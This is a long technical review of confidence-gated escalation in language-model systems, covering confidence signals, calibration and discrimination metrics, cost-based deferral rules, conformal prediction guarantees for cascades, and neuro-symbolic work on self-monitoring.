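# Confidence-Gated Escalation: Controllers That Monitor a Neural Model and Send Hard Cases to Slower Reasoning

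## How a confidence gate works and how it is scored

A confidence gate is a component of an AI system that decides, for each case, whether to keep the answer from a fast solver, which is a neural model, or escalate the case by passing it to a slow solver. The fast solver might be a small language model or a large one that answers without extended reasoning. The slow solver may be a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, a bigger model, a symbolic planner or a person.

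A confidence gate is meant to save computation, since most questions do not need long reasoning. Ideally, only the questions the model gets wrong would go to the slow solver, but the gate has to choose them before the answers are checked. It therefore relies on a score that tends to be higher when the answer is right. This setup can fail if the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones, if the system does not act on a good score, or if the slow solver also gets the hard cases wrong.

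### The loop

The fast solver answers each case first. The controller decides whether to keep that answer by comparing a signal about it, usually a number between 0 and 1, with a threshold. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) write this rule for a model h, a score g and a threshold τ. Given a case x, the system outputs h(x) if g(x, h) ≥ τ and otherwise abstains. A gate with escalation instead calls the slow solver when the score is below τ and returns that solver's answer.

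The controller may be a separate module, as in the SOFAI ("slow and fast AI") architecture, or a single line of code that compares two numbers. Some controllers can also ask the fast solver to try again. A cascade is a series of models, each of which either answers or passes the case to the next. A router chooses a model from the question alone, which saves the computation of a first attempt but means there is no answer to inspect when choosing.

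Suppose the fast solver gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the slow solver would get 900. The gate escalates 300 questions, including 150 of the fast solver's 200 errors. Of the 700 answers it keeps, 650 are right. The slow solver gets 240 of the escalated questions right, so the whole system scores 650 + 240 = 890. Escalating 300 questions at random would give 830, because the fast solver would get 80% of the 700 it keeps (560) and the slow solver 90% of its 300 (270). If the fast solver uses 1 unit of compute per question and the slow solver uses 10, the gated system uses 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 units. Sending every question straight to the slow solver would use 10,000 units and produce ten more right answers.

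The slow solver gets 240 of the 300 escalated questions right, or 80%, well below its usual 90%, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. The fast solver had already answered half of these questions correctly, and on those the second answer can at best match the first. According to *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), escalation helps only where the small model has failed and the large one succeeds. The net gain from 300 calls to the slow solver is therefore 90 right answers (240 minus 150).

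### The signals

*Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts the signals that come from the model itself into four types: token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement among samples, and internal activations. Verifiers provide a fifth type of signal, since they check the answer rather than the model's confidence in it.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. The model computes these probabilities as it writes, so using them takes almost no extra computation, provided the company that serves the model exposes them. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses the average log probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score and describes it as a measure of fluency. The score's weakness is that a high probability reflects what sounds plausible given the training data, as *Certainty robustness* (2026)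 points out, and a falsehood can sound very plausible. A related method, P(True), asks the model a yes-or-no question about whether its answer is right and uses the probability of "yes" as the score, which adds roughly one token.

To measure agreement among samples, the gate asks the model the same question several times and counts the matching answers. If seven answers out of ten match, the confidence is 0.7. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives 20 samples as an example. Sampling can use more resources than the gate saves. In the example above, ten samples from the fast solver use as much as one answer from the slow solver, and the gate would use 13,000 units in total, compared with 10,000 for the slow solver alone. Agreement also fails to detect any mistake that the model makes every time.

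The most direct method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes a few tokens, or more if the model reasons first, and it works on systems that return only text. But models mostly overstate their confidence, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and their answers cluster. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of responses on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers, and a threshold cannot separate cases that share a number. The model may still hold better information than its percentages show. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which stated confidence was close to useless, while classifiers reading the same model's internal activations did noticeably better on the same questions, with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly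 chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Such a classifier, called a probe, is usually small and linear, and is trained on examples where the right answer is known. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that running a trained probe takes less computation than generating a single token. A probe needs access to the model's internals, and one trained on one kind of question may miss errors of another kind.

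A verifier can be a test suite for a program, a constraint checker for a plan, or a second model trained to grade answers. Tests take little compute to run, but most questions don't have them, and a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers. Learned graders apply more widely but make more mistakes. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, generated four answers per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a separate reward model choose among them. This raised the cost per question from $0.29 to $1.32 and accuracy from 48.3% to 49.8%. At least one of the four answers was right on 60.5% of the questions, so the reward model chose a wrong answer on 10.7% of the questions when a right one was available.

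No single signal works best for every model and set of questions. Yang and colleagues compared several signals on three open models and seven sets of questions, and the probe gave the most benefit for the resources it used. But for gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was the best or second-best method on nearly every set, while for Qwen3-8B it sometimes did worse than random numbers. Anyone building a gate therefore has to test the signal on the model they intend to use.

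Developers have to test a confidence gate again when the model changes. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven open models on new facts and then asked each model whether it could answer various questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the yes-or-no judgement fell in six. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy rose by 12 points while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely better than chance. A further round of training on the judgement itself repaired the damage. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) also warns that the thresholds it found may not transfer to new models, prompts or tasks.

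### Monitoring and control

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object level, which performs the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. The meta-level monitors the object level by receiving information from it, and controls it by starting, continuing or stopping its processes. Control returns no information about the object level, so a system also needs monitoring. In a confidence gate, the fast solver is the object level, reading the confidence score is monitoring, and deciding whether to accept the answer or escalate is control.

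Their account of human recall includes something very like a confidence gate. A person who retrieves a plausible answer compares their confidence in it with a threshold and gives the answer if it passes. Otherwise, they keep searching, and if they find nothing better, they may lower the threshold and give the first answer.

Either monitoring or control can fail while the other works. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but then recalled only 49% of the items. They acted on their judgement, but it was wrong. Control can also fail while monitoring works. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models, distinguishes systems that have information about their own accuracy but do not adjust to it from systems that apply a blanket policy, such as withholding answers whether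 or not they are right. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's taxonomy of cognitive abilities, also lists monitoring and control separately. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) rewrote the psychological theory as an algorithm for language models, but they ran no experiments with it.

AI researchers have also borrowed the names of two self-reports. Cao and colleagues use "feeling of knowing" for a score between 0 and 1 that the model gives before it tries to solve a problem, under a prompt that forbids any working. They use "judgment of learning" for a second score that the model gives after each attempt, for how likely that answer is to be right.

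The AI literature uses "feeling of knowing" and "judgment of learning" somewhat differently from Nelson and Narens. For them, a feeling of knowing concerns something the person cannot currently recall, such as a name on the tip of the tongue. A judgment of learning is a forecast of how well the person will do on a later test of something they can recall now. They put confidence in an answer already given in a separate category, retrospective judgment, which the AI literature now calls judgment of learning. The AI version of feeling of knowing has a closer precedent in the very fast judgment a quiz contestant makes before pressing the buzzer.

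What a confidence score should estimate depends on whether it is computed before or after the model answers. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. If it gets a question right 60% of the time, the best possible score before it answers is 0.6. After it answers, the best possible score is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Yang and colleagues call the first target capability calibration and the second response calibration. A router needs an estimate of the model's capability, while a gate that inspects a finished answer needs an estimate of whether that answer is right.

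### Scoring the signal

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), users misread a poorly calibrated score, while a score with no discrimination doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

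The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

AUROC measures discrimination. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average of (s − c)², where s is the confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

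Cacioli gives an example of how far calibration and discrimination can diverge. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Model B reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and it is right 80% of the time. Its average confidence of 88% is too high, and its ECE is worse than model A's. Yet a gate on model B with a threshold of 80% would escalate every error and nothing else, while a gate on model A could only escalate everything or nothing. Psychologists knew this well before language models existed. In a footnote, Nelson and Narens separate absolute from relative accuracy and quote an earlier judgement that relative accuracy "is a more fundamental aspect of probabilistic functioning".

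AUROC summarizes all thresholds in one number, but a gate runs at one threshold, or at most a few. The risk-coverage curve shows coverage and risk at each threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the fast solver answers itself, and risk is the error rate among those cases. In the 1,000-question example, coverage is 70% and risk is 50/700, or 7.1%. Lowering the threshold until the gate accepts everything would raise coverage to 100% and risk to 20%. A perfect ranking would accept all 800 right answers before the first wrong one, so it would make no errors at 70% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the real curve and this ideal the selective classification gap. The curve does not account for the slow solver, so two gates with identical curves can have quite different total error counts if one escalates errors that the slow solver can fix and the other escalates errors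 that it repeats.

Some researchers use a measure from psychology called meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"). In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart, such as a faint tone and silence. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the real observer's confidence ratings. Because the two have the same units, dividing meta-d′ by d′ measures how much of the information behind the answers also reached the confidence ratings. *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* (Trinh, Pham and colleagues, 2025) recomputes meta-d′ every 50 trials from the latest 100 and uses it to choose which of several models to trust.

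The ratio assumes a choice between two alternatives, so it does not suit open-ended questions such as "Who wrote this novel?" Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of his paper but then withdrew it, because treating free-form answers as two-way choices keeps the ratio near 1 whatever the model does. He now divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. The result is 0 when confidence is uninformative, and the calculation does not require a two-way choice.

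All of these measures depend on marking the answers correctly. Cacioli's automatic marker missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's because it failed on answers that put the correct name inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the AUROC of one model, Mistral, fell from 0.855 to 0.792, and a main result of the earlier versions, that less accurate models had more informative confidence, no longer held.

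### What rescaling can and cannot fix

Poor calibration is easy to fix. With a few hundred answers graded for correctness, an engineer can fit a curve that maps each stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. If the curve always rises, it preserves the ranking of cases, so the gate escalates exactly the same cases once its threshold is converted to the new scale.

In the running example, suppose the threshold is 97% and the fast solver states 99% confidence on the 700 answers that the gate keeps and 95% on the 300 that it escalates. The true accuracies are 92.9% and 50%. Rescaling replaces the stated figures with the true ones. The old threshold would then send all 1,000 questions to the slow solver, but any threshold between 50% and 92.9% would escalate the same 300 as before. The last column of the table adds a model that states 80% confidence on every answer.

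| | As stated | After rescaling | Flat 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 700 and the 300 | 99%, 95% | 92.9%, 50% | 80%, 80% |
| ECE | 0.178 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.121 | 0.160 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Before rescaling, the useful signal has a worse ECE and Brier score than the flat 80% signal, even though the flat signal could not run a gate. Rescaling makes the ECE perfect but leaves the system's final score at 890.

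Calibration can still have a small effect on the order of cases. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can reorder some cases slightly when there are more than two options. Methods that put scores into bins create ties, which are then broken arbitrarily. Rabanser and Papernot tested three image classifiers and found that temperature scaling improved ECE on all of them but left the selective classification gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does change the order, narrowed the gap most.

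The same pattern appears in language models. Cao and colleagues gave nine models a diagnostic set of 100 problems. Gemini 3 Flash's feeling-of-knowing score ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.818, but its percentages were badly off, with an ECE of 0.465. A small classifier trained on the model's two self-reports lowered the ECE to 0.149, with an AUROC of 0.834. The same procedure gave Gemma 4 a much better ECE of 0.044 but an AUROC of only 0.699. A hundred problems is a small sample, but on these results Gemini 3 Flash would make the better gate, even though Gemma 4's percentages are more accurate.

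## When escalation pays: decision rules and statistical guarantees

A gate needs a rule that turns its signal into a decision. Decision theory supplies one if the designer can quantify how bad an error is relative to a call to the slow solver.

### From rejecting a case to thinking longer

The oldest such rule is for systems that have no slow solver. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern recognition systems that may reject a case instead of classifying it. Let the loss be 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when 1 − p is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers if p is above 0.8. The system answers whether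 p is 0.88 or 0.96, so its estimate of p only has to be on the correct side of the threshold.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejection, whatever happens to the case afterwards. With escalation, the outcome depends on how well the slow solver does. Rational metareasoning, a theory that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991, is closer to this situation. It values each possible computation by the expected improvement in the final decision, minus a penalty for the resources used. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the agent keeps computing while some computation has positive value and otherwise acts on what it already has. The penalty is usually for time or energy, according to *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024).

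In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, Liu (1999) says that computing is pointless when the gain doesn't justify the time or when the computation can't make any difference. The second case matters a great deal for confidence gates, because a system may be very unsure of its answer and still be just as likely to be wrong after more computation.

Working out the value of a long series of computations can itself take a lot of computation. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by assuming that the agent can perform at most one more computation. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that whenever this short-sighted rule continues, the optimal rule continues too, so the short-sighted rule can only err by stopping too early. In a cascade of two models, the two rules agree because there is only one further step. In a cascade of three, a gate that considers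 only the next model might stop because the middle model would add nothing, even though the last model would have corrected the answer.

### The benefit rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for escalation. Let p₁ be the fast solver's chance of being right on a given question, p₂ the slow solver's chance, and c the price of escalating, measured in errors. Keeping the fast answer costs 1 − p₁ on average. Escalating costs 1 − p₂ + c. Escalation is cheaper when

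p₂ − p₁ > c

so the gate should escalate when the slow solver's chance of being right exceeds the fast solver's by more than the price. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that no other rule has a lower expected cost. They also show that a wrong decision costs the difference between p₂ − p₁ and c, so mistakes on borderline questions do little harm.

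An ordinary confidence gate uses only p₁, which can be the wrong test. Suppose the gate escalates any question with p₁ below 60%, and the penalty for escalating is 0.1. On question A, both solvers have a 40% chance of being right. On question B, the fast solver has a 70% chance and the slow solver has a 95% chance.

| | Fast solver | Slow solver | Gain | Confidence gate | Benefit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
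| Question A | 40% | 40% | 0 | Escalates | Keeps |
| Question B | 70% | 95% | 25 points | Keeps | Escalates |

With 100 questions like A and 100 like B, the confidence gate gets 40 + 70 = 110 right and the benefit rule gets 40 + 95 = 135. Each makes 100 calls to the slow solver. Raising the confidence gate's threshold enough to escalate B also escalates A, so the gate then gets 135 right but takes 200 calls. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the fast solver's confidence in this example already matches its accuracy.

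In practice, operators are more likely to know what share of questions they can escalate than what fraction of an error, c, a call to the slow solver is worth. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, every limit on that share corresponds to some value of c. Operators can therefore rank questions by expected gain and escalate from the top until they reach the limit.

The 1,000-question example from the previous section fits this rule. Escalation gains 30 points per call on the 300 questions that the gate sends on, and would gain only 1.4 points per call on the other 700. For any threshold between 1.4 and 30 points per call, the gate is correct to escalate only the 300.

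### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues also worked out when a gate can work without estimating the slow solver's accuracy. Confidence does as well as the benefit rule if ranking questions by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂. This means the slow solver must help most on the questions the fast solver is least likely to get right.

The simplest case is a slow solver that is equally reliable on every question. If it is always right, p₂ = 1 and the benefit rule becomes "escalate when 1 − p₁ > c", which is Chow's rule. Ranking questions by the fast solver's confidence also works when the slow solver's accuracy varies, as long as the slow solver's accuracy falls more slowly than the fast solver's. For example, if the fast solver's chances of being right on three questions are 90%, 60% and 20%, and the slow solver's are 95%, 80% and 60%, escalation gains 5, 20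 and 40 percentage points, so the questions with the lowest confidence gain the most.

The paper tests three situations in which this condition fails, all with image classifiers. In one, the first model, MobileNet V2, was trained on all the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The second, a larger network, specialised in dogs: it was trained on every dog image and a varying fraction of the rest. When that fraction was 100%, taking the second model's confidence into account made little difference. When it was only 4% or 2%, the confidence gate did clearly worse, because it sent the second model difficult pictures of things other than dogs.

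In another experiment, the researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another image collection. Both models could then only guess on those classes. The first model had low confidence on these images, so the gate kept sending them to the second model, which did no better. These images are like question A, and a language model might have the same problem with questions that are ambiguous or have no known answer.

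In the last experiment, some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, while the test images were spread evenly over all classes. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence did not fully reflect this advantage.

A gate can't look up p₂ without calling the slow solver, but it can learn to predict the gain. Jitkrittum and colleagues ran both models on a held-out set of images and marked each image +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. They trained a small network to predict this mark from the first model's output probabilities. These carry more information than the highest probability alone, which is all a confidence gate uses. For example, they may show that the image is probably a dog even if the breed is unclear. The learned rules beat confidence in all three situations, though they added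 little with ordinary training data.

If the second model's errors follow no pattern that the first model's output reveals, the best prediction of p₂ is a constant, and the learned rule becomes a confidence gate. A learned rule can also overfit, even when its network is small. In one version of the dog experiment, a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units did well on its training images but not on new ones. The paper leaves language models to future work, so these experiments show that confidence gates can fail in these ways but not how often they do so on text.

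### The cost of the controller

The benefit rule leaves out the cost of running the controller. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning that argues for self-monitoring as a general design principle, include it in the quantity they propose to minimize:

average over cases of (task loss + a × cost of the chosen mode) + b × overhead of the controller

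A mode is a way of handling a case, such as answering with a particular model. The weights a and b convert compute and overhead into the same units as task loss. Using one mode for every case has no overhead, so a controller is worth using only if its total savings across individual cases exceed its overhead.

In the 1,000-question example, suppose one error is as bad as spending 100 units of compute. The fast solver alone makes 200 errors and uses 1,000 units, equivalent to 210 errors in total. The slow solver alone makes 100 errors and uses 10,000 units, equivalent to 200. The gated system makes 110 errors and uses 4,000 units, equivalent to 150. The controller is therefore worth using if its overhead is below the equivalent of 50 errors, or 5 units per question. Reading token probabilities adds much less than that. Drawing ten samples from the fast solver adds 9 units per question, which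 raises the gated system's total to 240, worse than either solver alone.

The penalty for an error matters as much as the overhead. In this example, even a controller with no overhead is worthwhile only if the penalty is between 33 and 600 units. Below that range the fast solver should answer everything, and above it the slow solver should. Chuprov and colleagues leave the general question of which systems benefit to future research.

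### Conformal prediction, step by step

The benefit rule minimizes average cost, but an operator may instead want a guarantee, such as that no more than 5% of answers are wrong. A threshold on raw confidence does not provide one, because a confidence of, say, 0.8 does not correspond to any particular error rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a proven guarantee. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, July 2026) applies it to cascades of language models that answer multiple-choice questions.

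The operator first sets aside a calibration set of questions with known answers that were not used to build the system. The fast solver answers each question 16 times. Each answer option's score is 1 minus the share of samples that chose it, so popular options have low scores. The operator records the score of the right answer to each question.

When these recorded scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration questions and α is the tolerated miss rate. With 199 questions and α = 0.10, that is the 180th lowest score. The right answer to a new question also has a score, but it is unknown. If the question comes from the same source as the calibration set, that score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 180,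 and so no higher than the threshold. This holds however good the model is and whether or not its confidence is calibrated.

For each new question, the system forms a prediction set from every option whose score is at or below the threshold. By the argument above, this set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the set holds exactly one option, the cascade accepts it. If it holds several options or none, the cascade escalates the question to the next model, which repeats the procedure with its own threshold.

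In an example from the paper, the 16 samples split 10, 4, 1 and 1 among options A to D, giving scores of 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, the set contains only A, so the cascade accepts it. With a threshold of 0.8, the set contains A and B, so the cascade escalates. A smaller α means a higher threshold, larger sets and more escalation. The paper's example reverses this relationship by pairing the low threshold with a small α, although its cost analysis gets the relationship right.

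### What the theorem promises

Dou and colleagues prove that in a cascade of K models, the chance that a question is both accepted and answered wrongly is at most K × α. If a model accepts a wrong answer, its prediction set contains only that answer and so misses the right one. Each model's set misses the right answer with probability at most α, and summing over the K models gives the bound. An operator who wants at most 10% accepted errors from two models can therefore set α to 0.05 for each.

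This bound is weaker than it may sound because it limits accepted errors as a share of all questions. Suppose the cascade accepts answers to 20 of 100 questions, and 10 of those answers are wrong. The 10% bound holds, yet half of the accepted answers are wrong. The other 80 questions have reached the last model without producing a single-option set. For these, the cascade returns the last model's most frequent answer, which the theorem doesn't cover.

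A stronger result would follow if each model's sets were still reliable on the questions it accepts. Dou and colleagues assume this but do not prove it. The assumption may not hold for the slow solver in particular, because its threshold comes from all the calibration questions, but it receives only the questions the fast solver passes to it, which are probably harder.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had already established a guarantee about accepted answers. It used language models to judge which of two responses a person would prefer, and escalated to stronger judges when a weaker one had low confidence. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as follows. The operator chooses a maximum error rate α and a risk δ that the guarantee fails. The calibration procedure tests confidence thresholds, starting very high and working downwards.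 At each threshold, it counts the errors among the calibration answers that pass and computes an upper limit on the true error rate. For example, with 100 accepted answers, no errors and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 3%. The procedure uses a threshold only if this limit is at or below α. The accepted answers are then right at least 1 − α of the time, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Jung and colleagues guaranteed more than 80% agreement with people on a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached that level. Their system judged almost 80% of the cases and gave no verdict on the rest, and much cheaper models such as Mistral-7B did some of the judging. For an operator who will show accepted answers to users, this kind of guarantee is more useful than a limit on accepted errors as a share of all questions.

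### Conformal Cascade in practice

Dou and colleagues tested pairs of small and large models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral and Phi) on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks, 72 combinations in all. They used 30% of each benchmark for calibration. With α = 0.10, the final prediction set missed the right answer in at most 13.8% of cases, below the proven limit of 20%. The miss rate exceeded 12% in seven combinations, so the stronger limit of 10% held only approximately.

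A method can also have a low miss rate without doing anything useful. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Llama cascade had a miss rate of zero because the small model's prediction set typically contained all four options. Every question went to the large model, and the best accuracy at any setting was 35.3%. At α = 0.10, no family's small model accepted any questions on five of the 18 benchmarks, and Phi's small model accepted none on 14 of them.

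The paper also reports that the conformal method was more accurate than simpler gates in 49 of the 72 combinations, tied in 6 and less accurate in 17. But the researchers used the test results to pick the best of 15 settings for the conformal method and of 12 for the simpler gates. An operator would have to choose settings without those results, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate either method would be in use.

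One proposed reason for the gains, that the prediction set removes unpopular wrong answers before the vote, is also hard to accept. The most popular option has the lowest score, so every non-empty set contains it. Picking the most popular option in the set therefore gives the same answer as an ordinary majority vote unless there is a tie. With Llama on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, every question went to the large model at α = 0.10. The cascade still got 7.2% of the hardest questions right, against 3.4% for a majority vote over the same samples. The filter can't have caused that difference, though the way the cascade breaks ties might have.

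The cascade's cost depends on how often the small model's set holds exactly one option, since only then is its answer accepted. If the large model costs 2.7 times as much as the small one, the ratio assumed in the paper, the cascade is cheaper than always using the large model when it accepts the small model's answer on more than 1/2.7, or 37%, of questions. At 80% acceptance it saves 43%. If the large model costs ten times as much, the cascade breaks even at 10% acceptance. These figures assume 16 samples from each model used. If one sample from the small model costs 1 unit, a single answer from the large model costs 2.7 units at the paper's ratio, while even a question that is not escalated costs 16.

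Like the confidence gate, the conformal rule ignores whether the slow solver would do better. It depends on how spread out the fast solver's answers are. In the Gemma test, the large model was right in fewer than a quarter of its samples on 733 MMLU questions. The small model got 19.1% of these questions right, and the cascade got 5.5%. Selecting questions by the large model's failures favors the small model in this comparison, but the cascade still replaced right answers with wrong ones.

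### Dividing the error budget among stages

In November 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues extended this work in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*. Their method, CompCRC, gives each model in the cascade its own share of a total error budget and checks each share separately. It sets an ordinary confidence threshold for each model, so it needs only one answer per model instead of 16. It also works on arithmetic problems with no list of options.

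The budgets can be added together because at most one model accepts each question. Suppose a model accepts 10 of the system's 100 questions and gets 2 of them wrong. Its error rate on accepted questions is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the whole system's error rate. The contributions from all the models sum to the system's total rate of accepted errors.

Sun and colleagues choose error budgets and thresholds on one set of data, select among the resulting candidates on another, and then freeze the choice. They then test each model on a separate certification set. If the cascade accepts m wrong answers from a model on n questions, that model passes when (m + 1)/(n + 1) is no larger than its budget. Adding 1 to both counts treats the next, unseen question as another accepted error. The cascade is used only if every model passes. Otherwise, a fallback chosen in advance takes over.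 Sun and colleagues prove that the expected rate of accepted errors for the whole procedure stays within the total budget. When certification fails, the tests also show which models exceeded their budgets. On MMLU with a total budget of 30%, the first two models used about 2 and 2.6 times their budgets, while the third stayed well within its own.

The proof counts every fallback answer as zero accepted errors, even when the answer is wrong, so a cascade that always failed certification would satisfy the theorem no matter how poor its fallback was. This mattered little in the main experiments, because all the cascades passed certification and at most 3 of 300 test questions ended without an accepted answer.

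Even the smallest budgets that passed were very loose, at 30% on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 35% on MMLU and 40% on HellaSwag (choosing the likely end of a passage). The theorem also applies only to a budget fixed in advance, so an operator can't try several and claim the guarantee for the smallest that passes. At the 45% budget used for the main comparison, CompCRC accepted four to six fewer errors per 300 questions than a version that certified the system as a whole. But the middle model of the three was more accurate and cheaper on all three benchmarks when it answered every question by itself. The costs below are relative to a simple routing system.

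| Benchmark | Middle model: accuracy | Middle model: cost | CompCRC: accuracy | CompCRC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.0% | 1.10 | 83.3% | 1.29 |
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 1.05 | 75.3% | 1.11 |
| HellaSwag | 69.3% | 1.07 | 65.0% | 1.11 |

Sun and colleagues also ran a three-model Conformal Cascade on the same 300 MMLU questions. It got 85.0% right, five more questions than CompCRC, but cost almost 18 times as much, largely because it used 16 samples per model.

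### Exchangeability and averages

All of these guarantees hold only if the calibration cases are representative of later cases. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new case would not change the probability of any outcome. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. In the conformal argument, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the 200 places. Dou and colleagues split each benchmark at random, so their test questions met the condition by design. A company that calibrates on last year's questions can't be sure that this year's questions will meet it.

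Even when the condition holds, the conformal guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose 10% of questions are hard and the guarantee allows a 10% miss rate. Prediction sets can meet the guarantee by containing the right answer to every easy question, even if they miss it on every hard one. Calibrating separately on each known group of questions can give a guarantee for each group, if there are enough labelled examples. Dou and colleagues note that a useful guarantee for each individual question is impossible without further assumptions.

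The average is also taken over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a failure rate above the target. *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which describes a system that routes business queries among four models, used 500 calibration examples for each task and model and aimed for at most 5% accepted failures. The measured rate was 4.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 6.6%, so the true rate may have been above the target. The stated guarantee also does not follow from the threshold the paper describes, which is a high percentile of the uncertainty scores among answers that were good enough. This threshold limits how many good answers the system escalates, but not how many bad answers it accepts.

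When the questions change, the proof no longer applies. If the model finds the new questions harder, the right answers tend to have higher scores, and more than the promised share of them fall above the old threshold. The theorems put no limit on the excess. Guo and colleagues found that accepted failures rose to 8.1% when they moved their system to a different domain. The operator might not notice such a rise, because measuring it requires newly labelled answers. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend using conformal thresholds as a starting point and monitoring the system in use.

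## The neuro-symbolic critique: what is missing and what error rules can do

A confidence gate reduces its assessment of an answer to one number. An engineer who sees a score of 0.6 learns that the answer is doubtful, but not why. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or solvers, have proposed signals that include a reason, such as "the model labelled this car both a Toyota and American".

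Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe neuro-symbolic AI as a family of methods. Some developers add logical rules to a network's training objective, which penalizes the network for breaking them. Others use a language model to translate a question into logic, then run a solver on the result. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, pairs a language model with an engine that deduces what follows from known facts. Belle and Marcus argue that larger networks alone won't reason reliably, but the studies of language models they cite date from 2022 to 2025, and models have improved greatly since. They also concede that neuro-symbolic methods are probably not sufficient alone, and that a network trained with a rule may still break it, which is a reason to check answers while the system runs as well as during training.

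### How much the field has studied self-monitoring

Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, counted how often neuro-symbolic researchers work on metacognition. They define it as a system's capacity to "monitor, evaluate, and adjust its own reasoning and learning processes" by combining neural networks with symbolic representations. They describe it as a controller that sits above the other parts of a system and directs effort to whichever part suits the task.

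A search of five databases for peer-reviewed work in English from 2020 to 2024 found 1,428 papers. Removing 641 duplicates and rejecting 395 papers on title and abstract left 392. Of those, 167 had public code, and nine of these were rejected after a full reading. Of the final 158 papers, 99 (63%) dealt with learning and inference and only 8 (5%) with metacognition.

The 5% figure depends heavily on the rules of the review. Colelough and Regli waived the public-code rule for metacognition because they found no code for any paper in that category. The count would have been zero if they had applied the rule to every category, and the eight papers would have been about 2% of the 392 if they had waived it for all of them. They also put Plan-SOFAI, a planner from the SOFAI family of systems with a separate controller, under learning and inference. Their search required the term "neuro-symbolic",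 which most papers on the confidence of language models don't use.

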